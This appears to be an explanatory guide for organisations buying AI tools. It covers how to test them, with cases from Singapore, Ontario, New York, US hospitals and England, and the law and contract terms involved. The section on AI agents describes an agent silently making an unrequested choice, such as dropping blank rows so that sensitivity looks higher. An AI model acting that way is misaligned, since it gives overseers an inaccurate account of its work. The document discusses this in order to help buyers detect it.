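In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that were deploying language-model tools with 16 outside testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports that 13 of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Participants rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or unsafe content, because no public benchmark covers a particular bank's manuals or a hospital's files. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

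The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows what work the testing involved but not how well the tools performed. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which began in July 2025 according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

One of the tools summarised medical reports at Changi General Hospital and recommended when patients should return for checks. The testers compared the tool's recommendations with an expert's and checked the facts it had extracted from the reports. They used an ordinary program to apply the medical guideline to those facts. This showed whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline. A buyer can do the same if the tool displays the extracted facts.

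Buyers who hire a specialist still need to check the statistics. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts. In an article included in the Singapore report, the co-founder of one testing firm puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure.

If real records are too private to use, the buyer can write mock cases. Ontario tested AI scribes on simulated appointments before recommending 20 of them to doctors in 2024. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed and 17 missed important details about mental health. Some scribes also invented blood tests or referrals for therapy, according to CP24 (2026).

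According to a CBC report reposted by Boolokam, the evaluators used two conversations per scribe. That is far too few to approve a product, since a scribe that made no errors in either could still make them in up to 78% of conversations. But two conversations can be enough to justify concern, because a scribe that recorded the wrong drug in 5% of conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of doing so in at least one of two. If all the scribes were tested on the same recordings, one difficult drug name could have led many of them to make an error. Testing them on more conversations with other drugs would have shown whether it did.

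Ontario recommended all 20 anyway. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) concluded that the province had not evaluated the scribes adequately. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the minister responsible replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in real appointments. That defence is weak because, unless the vendors fixed the faults and someone tested the scribes again, doctors had good reason to expect similar errors in use.

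The tasks also need to cover the buyer's different users. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study that compared an AI scribe with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A tool that answers correctly once may not do so every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers, averaged only 86%.

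To estimate the chance that a model will answer one question correctly *k* times, the researchers used the number of correct answers, *c*, in *n* runs:

chance that *k* runs are all correct = [*c* × (*c* − 1) × … × (*c* − *k* + 1)] ÷ [*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *k* + 1)]

If a model is correct in five of six runs, its success rate on a single run is 83%. The chance that four runs picked at random from those six are all correct is (5 × 4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3), or 33%.

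If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 in a row would all be right about 61% of the time. The real figure was higher because each model's errors clustered on certain questions.

| | One try | Same question, four tries | Four related questions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Repeating a question revealed almost nothing new about GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, but asking related questions revealed more. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, gave inconsistent answers even to the same question. A buyer can start by running 20 tasks five times each. If the answers hardly vary, rewording the inputs is a better use of the markers' time than more repeats.

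These figures probably overstate the errors in ordinary office work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure for groups of questions without images.

New York City's chatbot for business owners had the same weakness, with much more serious consequences. The city launched it in 2023, using contractors and Microsoft's cloud platform. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists tested it in 2024, it answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The city kept it online, added warnings and corrected some answers.

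Auditors retested the chatbot for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could help with a summer programme for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors noted that such failures may particularly affect people who speak English as a second language. A buyer should therefore reword its test questions to match how its own users write, including their mistakes.

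The city claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the city had not divided by the number of questions people asked. Doing so gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. In two months, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but only about 2% of the number of questions, and the city preferred the 2% figure. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because few users leave ratings and a shopkeeper may not recognise a wrong legal answer.

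A better test would have been a list of questions with answers written by the agencies that enforce the rules. Even ten questions about tips, cash and the minimum wage would probably have revealed the worst errors before the launch. The city took the chatbot down by February 2026, after spending nearly $600,000 on its foundations alone.

### Testing a conversation

*Humanity's First Exam* tested only single questions, but a chatbot may give a good first answer and then lose track of what the user said. To test this, a buyer can have a staff member play the user from a short brief. For a housing chatbot, the staff member might play a tenant with a broken boiler and a newborn baby, and mention the baby only if the chatbot asks who lives there. Halfway through, they correct an earlier detail, such as the address.

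The markers then judge the whole conversation. They check whether the chatbot asked about vulnerable people, used the corrected address and gave the right advice at the end. Each conversation counts as one case in the statistics, however many messages it contains.

Language models can also simulate users. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one of the Singapore testers invented types of traveller and generated many prompts for each. This method covers more situations than staff could, but simulated users may write more clearly than real ones, so the buyer still needs some test conversations with people.

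### Automatic marking

Because people can't mark thousands of outputs, many testers have another language model do it. That model receives the task, the source material, the marking guide and the output, and returns a mark with a reason. Most of the Singapore testers did this, usually with people checking some of the marks.

Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of an automatic marker. Suppose people mark 200 draft replies and find serious errors in 20. The automatic marker flags 12 of those 20, along with 9 of the other 180. It agrees with the people on 183 of the 200 drafts, or 92%, but misses 40% of the serious errors. The buyer should calculate the marker's sensitivity and specificity, as for any other model.

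With 20 serious errors, the marker's true sensitivity could be from 36% to 81%. The buyer can get more examples by planting errors in good drafts. For a scribe, someone could change a drug's name, delete a remark about depression or add a referral that nobody made, much like the errors in Ontario. A marker that misses many planted errors is unfit for the job. One that catches them all still needs checking on real drafts, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

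The check also has to include outputs that the automatic marker passed. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's models to mark answers and an Anthropic model to review those marked wrong. The second model flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right. But it did not review answers marked right, so the check could not show whether the first model had passed wrong answers. The questions also had set answers or detailed criteria, which makes them easier to mark than a medical note.

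If the marker comes from the same family of models as the tool, it may share the tool's blind spots. The consultancy PwC warns of this in the Singapore report but says it has not seen the problem in its own assessments. Using a marker from another company is a cheap precaution.

Once the buyer has settled the marker's instructions, it needs a new set of human marks to measure the marker's errors and correct the results, as described in the section on sample size. If the marker misses many of the tool's serious errors, people should keep checking for those themselves and use the automatic marks only for minor matters such as tone or layout.

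### When the vendor changes the model

*Humanity's First Exam* also reports that Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during the project and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A buyer whose tool relied on the older model could have started getting answers from a different one without changing anything.

The contract should require notice of such changes, but the buyer can also detect them by keeping perhaps 100 marked tasks that the vendor has never seen and rerunning them every month and after each announced update. Because outputs vary even without an update, the buyer should run the set twice before any change to learn how much variation is normal. If 6 of the 100 tasks switch between pass and fail on those two runs, 7 switches after an update are no cause for concern, but 25 are. A new serious error needs investigating even if the total hasn't changed.

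The buyer's own changes also count as updates. New York's staff kept revising the information the chatbot drew on, and the auditors thought these revisions might partly explain its inconsistent answers.

Between reruns, a buyer can track how much staff edit the drafts, but the figure is hard to interpret. In California, the doctors typically changed 9% of a draft's words, and their individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left about 15% of the drafts unedited. If editing falls, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully. Grading a random sample of unedited drafts would help the buyer tell which.

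### Which earlier methods still work?

| Method | Use with tools that write text |
|---|---|
| Pass marks set beforehand | Unchanged, with a separate limit for serious errors |
| Sample-size calculations | Unchanged if each task counts once |
| Reference labels | Replaced by marks from a written guide |
| Altered cases | Extended to repeated runs and reworded inputs |
| Shadow deployment | Good for notes and summaries, poor for chatbots |
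| Checks without labels | Weak |
| AUROC, thresholds and score calibration | Rarely possible, because most tools give no score |
| Prediction sets | Only where the tool chooses from a fixed list |

The sample-size formulas require only a pass or fail for each task, so they also work when the output is text. But repeating a task adds less information than running a new one, just as another scan of the same patient adds less than a scan of a new patient, so it is usually better to run most tasks once and repeat only a few.

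Checks without labels can catch empty, cut-off or unusually long outputs. They can also count refusals, which would have helped in New York, where the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have been able to handle. They are much worse at finding fluent answers that are wrong, because a scribe that writes the wrong drug still produces a note of normal length and in ordinary medical language.

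Shadow deployment suits scribes and summarisers because the tool can draft a note from a real appointment while the doctor writes one as usual. With a chatbot, the buyer can record how it would have answered each person's first question, but the person's next message will respond to the human adviser's answer, not the chatbot's. To test the rest of the conversation, the buyer needs staff to play users, or a small group of real users who know they are trying a new tool and can reach a person if it fails.

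## Who can run these tests when the buyer has no specialists?

A buyer's own staff can do most of the work, but they usually need technical help to extract the data and check the analysis. US surveys suggest that small, independent hospitals have the most trouble getting that help.

### What hospitals do now

The American Hospital Association asks US hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most, according to ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Another 15% did not know, even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT.

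*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports a lower figure of 61%, from a study by Paige Nong's team at the University of Minnesota. The team used the 2023 round of the same survey, for which ONC gives 80% for any models and 63% for all or most, so the 61% is probably the stricter measure. The figures for bias support this, because the team's 44% matches ONC's figure for all or most models, while ONC's figure for any models is 73%. The 61% or 63% for 2023 is therefore best compared with the 71% for 2024. Testing became more thorough, but by less than a rise from 61% to 82% would suggest.

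The improvement didn't reach every kind of hospital.

| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Customers of the leading health-record vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% |
| Urban hospitals | 65% | 75% |
| Rural hospitals | 57% | 60% |
| Government-owned hospitals | 55% | 53% |

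The gap in reported testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. The wording of the question may explain part of it, since a member hospital can answer yes if another hospital in its system ran the test. Skills matter too. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often. Nong's team attributes this to the similar expertise needed to build and test models. A hospital that only buys models has less reason to employ people with that expertise.

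These surveys record that an evaluation took place but don't measure its quality. A hospital that looked at 20 records after going live would give the same answer as one that ran a planned test with 100 true cases.

Meanwhile, hospitals have more to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and 85% of those used products from third parties. Use of generative AI tools integrated with the health record, the only kind the 2024 survey covered, nearly doubled from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

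Some US hospitals using generative AI had little practice at testing models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), by Everson, Nong and Richwine, examined whether hospitals checked their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after deployment. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of these for most of their models, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI in their record systems.

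Hospitals that used any AI reported about nine uses on average. If testing each use took 50 to 100 hours, as was common in Singapore's pilot, testing nine would take 450 to 900 hours, or about three to six months of full-time work for one person. One product may cover several uses, so the real total could be lower. A small hospital still can't test everything at once, so it makes sense to begin with the tools whose errors could do serious harm and would be hard for staff to notice.

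### Dividing the work

In an acceptance test, the buyer's own staff choose and label the cases and decide which errors are acceptable. They may need technical help to draw the sample, extract the records, match the model's outputs to outcomes and analyse the results.

Labelling often takes the most time. If two housing officers each label 300 repair requests at two minutes per request, they will spend 20 hours between them before settling any disagreements. A statistician might need only a day, and should spend half of it before labelling starts, because a badly drawn sample is hard to fix afterwards.

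*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) describes a hospital audit of models meant to help doctors decide which patients to approach about end-of-life care. The audit covered three practice settings and took 115 person-hours, about three weeks of full-time work for one person, but spread over eight to ten months. A buyer should therefore request access to data long before it needs the results.

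Someone also has to be in charge of the tests. In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating models. Hospitals most often named a special committee (66%), followed by department heads (60%), and least often named IT staff (41%). A committee can set the pass marks, but one named person should make sure the test happens, and that person shouldn't be the product's main supporter.

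### Where to find technical help

| Source of help | Cost to the buyer | Independence | Access to local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Often included in the price | Low | Needs the inputs, but should not see the outcomes |
| Larger partner institution | Staff time or a fee | Good, unless it helped to develop the model | Needs a data agreement or must work on site |
| Public laboratory | Low if the state pays | High | Often uses its own test cases |
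| Commercial tester | Usually high | Better if the buyer pays | Set by contract |
| Ready-made tool | Low, apart from setting it up | Good if the buyer controls the cases | Data can stay on site |
| AI agent | Low | Better if the vendor did not supply it | Can write the program without seeing real records |

The vendor knows the product best and can often run it on thousands of past cases overnight, but it also has the most to lose from a poor result. In Aberdeen, the vendor ran the model but never saw the outcomes. This arrangement lets a buyer use the vendor's labour without letting the vendor assess its own model.

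A larger institution nearby is probably the best choice to run the tests for a small hospital or council, if one is willing. Health Education England's *Local validation* describes interviews in which people working with AI in the NHS doubted that every site could sustain its own testing. They suggested giving the work to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to central bodies, and sending staff from smaller organisations to work on larger centres' projects. A partner can bring its methods and analysts, but results from its own site can't replace testing at the buyer's.

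Few places have set up formal help for buyers without specialists. *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* describes a University of Minnesota resource hub that conducts research and collects materials on using AI safely for health systems across the state. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong has pointed to the federally established regional extension centers as a model. These centers helped small practices and rural hospitals adopt electronic records in the 2010s.

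Public laboratories can run tests that no single buyer could afford, as the National Physical Laboratory did for British police. But they test few products, and a council usually can't order a test. In the United States, ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, has a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on November 18, 2026, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, and hospitals can't yet rely on the project to test a product. They can already report problems with AI through ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems.

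Ready-made tools help mainly with the calculations. One is FAIVOR, which Dutch researchers describe as a "push-button" system (Slob, Akhmad and colleagues, in *FAIVOR*). It downloads a model into the hospital, so the patients' data never leave the building. It then runs the model on local patients, summarises their characteristics and calculates measures such as PPV. But someone must first package the model in a standard software container and register it with a description of its inputs. In the paper's example, a model for rectal cancer, the developers did this themselves. A vendor that keeps its model secret is unlikely to agree. The tool is also still in development and can't handle images. A buyer that already has the outputs and labels in a spreadsheet gains little from it, because the difficult steps are finding and labelling the cases.

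### Can an AI agent do the analysis?

An AI agent can write and run the whole analysis from a plain-language description. This could remove much of the need for a programmer, but there is little direct evidence on how reliably it works for hospital or council staff who can't read the code. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on health workers who build software with AI, warns that such tools can leave organisations running systems nobody there understands. It also cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

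The main danger is probably that the agent makes a reasonable-looking choice nobody asked it to make, rather than an arithmetic error. Suppose a test includes 100 patients with a disease. The model flags 72, misses 8 and returns no output for the other 20 because their files were incomplete. A program could drop the blank rows and report a sensitivity of 90%, or count them as missed patients, as the hospital might want, and report 72%, without showing an error message in either case.

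Staff can check for this without reading any code:

- Make up a file of about 50 cases with a known answer. Include blank outputs, a patient who appears twice and an outcome that isn't known yet, then see whether the program treats each one as the written plan requires.
- Count the true alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correct non-alerts in the real file with spreadsheet filters. These four numbers, plus the blanks, should add up to the number of cases.
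- Give the same written plan to an agent from another company and compare the two sets of counts. If they differ, the plan is probably ambiguous or one of the programs is wrong.

Two agents can misread a plan in the same way, so the buyer still needs the spreadsheet count even if their results match. To protect privacy, the buyer can give the agent only the column names and made-up rows, then have its own IT staff run the finished program on the real records. The buyer should keep the program and the instructions so somebody else can repeat the test after an update.

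Checking the program on a made-up file may be enough for a simple test of sensitivity and false alarms. A buyer should still have a statistician review the plan if it involves weighted samples, repeated looks at the data or prediction-powered inference, because the check can show that the program follows the plan but not that the plan is sound.

### England's chest-imaging programme

Even well-funded buyers can underestimate the time they need. In 2023 NHS England gave 12 regional networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, £21 million to buy AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, an average of about £318,000 per trust. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents.

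The networks were supposed to agree contracts by November 2023. The three that the researchers studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. The first trusts were due to start using the software in December 2023, but it was running in only 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

Much of the delay came from technical set-up, approvals and disputes with bidders, rather than from the quality of the AI. Trusts had different imaging systems, so staff often had to repeat the set-up at each one. Each trust also had its own approval forms and committees, and some committees met rarely. Losing bidders questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. A buyer with written pass marks and independent scores would find it easier to defend its decision.

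The work involved radiologists, radiographers, imaging IT managers, data-protection staff and procurement specialists. Ramsay and colleagues don't give the total hours, but they found that a dedicated project manager made an important difference. Without one, hospital staff managed the project on top of their usual jobs or relied on a network team with little spare time.

Even panels that included clinicians and technical staff were short of expertise. Some members weren't confident they could tell the competing products apart, and some said the bidders' documents were too long and technical. A few networks had each member score only the parts within their own expertise. Panel members also thought seeing the products run on local systems would have helped.

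Two of the 16 bidders won all the contracts in the study, although each network received between four and nine bids. Trusts buying the same product could have shared a test plan, a marking guide and an analyst, leaving each trust to run a smaller check on its own machines and patients. Some project teams tested the software on past images and ran it in shadow mode before going live, but the study doesn't report how accurate the software was.

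Seven of the ten networks struggled to supply the data NHS England wanted for measuring the programme's effects, often because staff had to link information from several systems. Central data systems and a data analyst made this easier. A local acceptance test needs the same kind of linking, so a buyer that can afford one extra person might do best to hire someone who knows its records.

An ordinary buyer would probably have more difficulty than the trusts in this programme, which had national funding, shared documents and weekly meetings where they could compare problems. The study also doesn't cover two networks that declined to join because they lacked the capacity, one of which was having extensive difficulties.

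### What the law requires

US federal agencies have the clearest duty to test. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. If an agency can't see the model or its data, as most buyers described here can't, it must find another way to test, such as sending queries and observing the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver.

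A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, calls for contracts that allow ongoing testing and monitoring and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Neither memorandum binds a city police force or a private hospital, but either buyer could copy the terms.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Many public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

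The Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to run an acceptance test on local cases. But the duty to monitor is a good reason to run one, because a deployer that has never measured local performance would have trouble noticing a decline.

In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal to postpone these duties. The start date moves from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as welfare, policing and recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A council that signs a three-year contract now will probably still be using the product when the duties begin, so it should secure access to logs and performance information at the start.

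Federal rules on predictive tools in American hospitals are getting weaker. The duty to show users a tool's source attributes ends on December 28, 2026, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office, in *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the rule ending that duty also stops requiring developers of certified software to manage the risks of these tools, or to keep reviewing their risk practices, as a condition of certification. The FDA still reviews AI that counts as a medical device, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside that review. For those tools, the remaining federal safeguard is a rule against discrimination, which would not catch a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

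### What to put in the contract

With so few legal rights to test a product, a buyer has to negotiate them before it signs. Useful terms include:

- **A test before full payment.** The buyer may run the model on its own past cases and in shadow, and may leave without penalty if the model misses the written pass marks.
- **Full outputs.** The vendor supplies every score the model produces, with the case number, time and version, in a file the buyer can export.
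- **Control of the outcomes.** The buyer may withhold the correct answers from the vendor and show all the results to an outside tester.
- **Notice of updates.** The vendor gives, say, 30 days' notice of any change to the model, threshold or input processing, and keeps the old version available while the buyer repeats its test.
- **Updated documentation.** The vendor describes its training data, validation and known limits, and revises the description with every new version.
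- **Freedom to share results.** The buyer may tell other organisations, regulators and the public how the model performed.

A small buyer may not get all of these terms from a large vendor. The test before full payment and the notice of updates are the two to insist on, because without them the buyer may learn about a failure only after it has paid or the model has changed. Councils or hospitals that negotiate together will have more influence and can share the cost of a tester.

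The buyer should also keep its own records. Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that clinician review raised the share to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Medicare could see this without access to the models because someone had recorded both decisions. The figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong.

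Finally, the buyer has to decide who can switch the model off. Schabacker urges hospitals to settle this before introducing a tool, and Health Data Management separates the decisions to override a single output, suspend the tool across a unit, and bring it back into use. The ward or office also needs a way to work without the model for as long as the repair takes, or the person in charge will be reluctant to suspend it.
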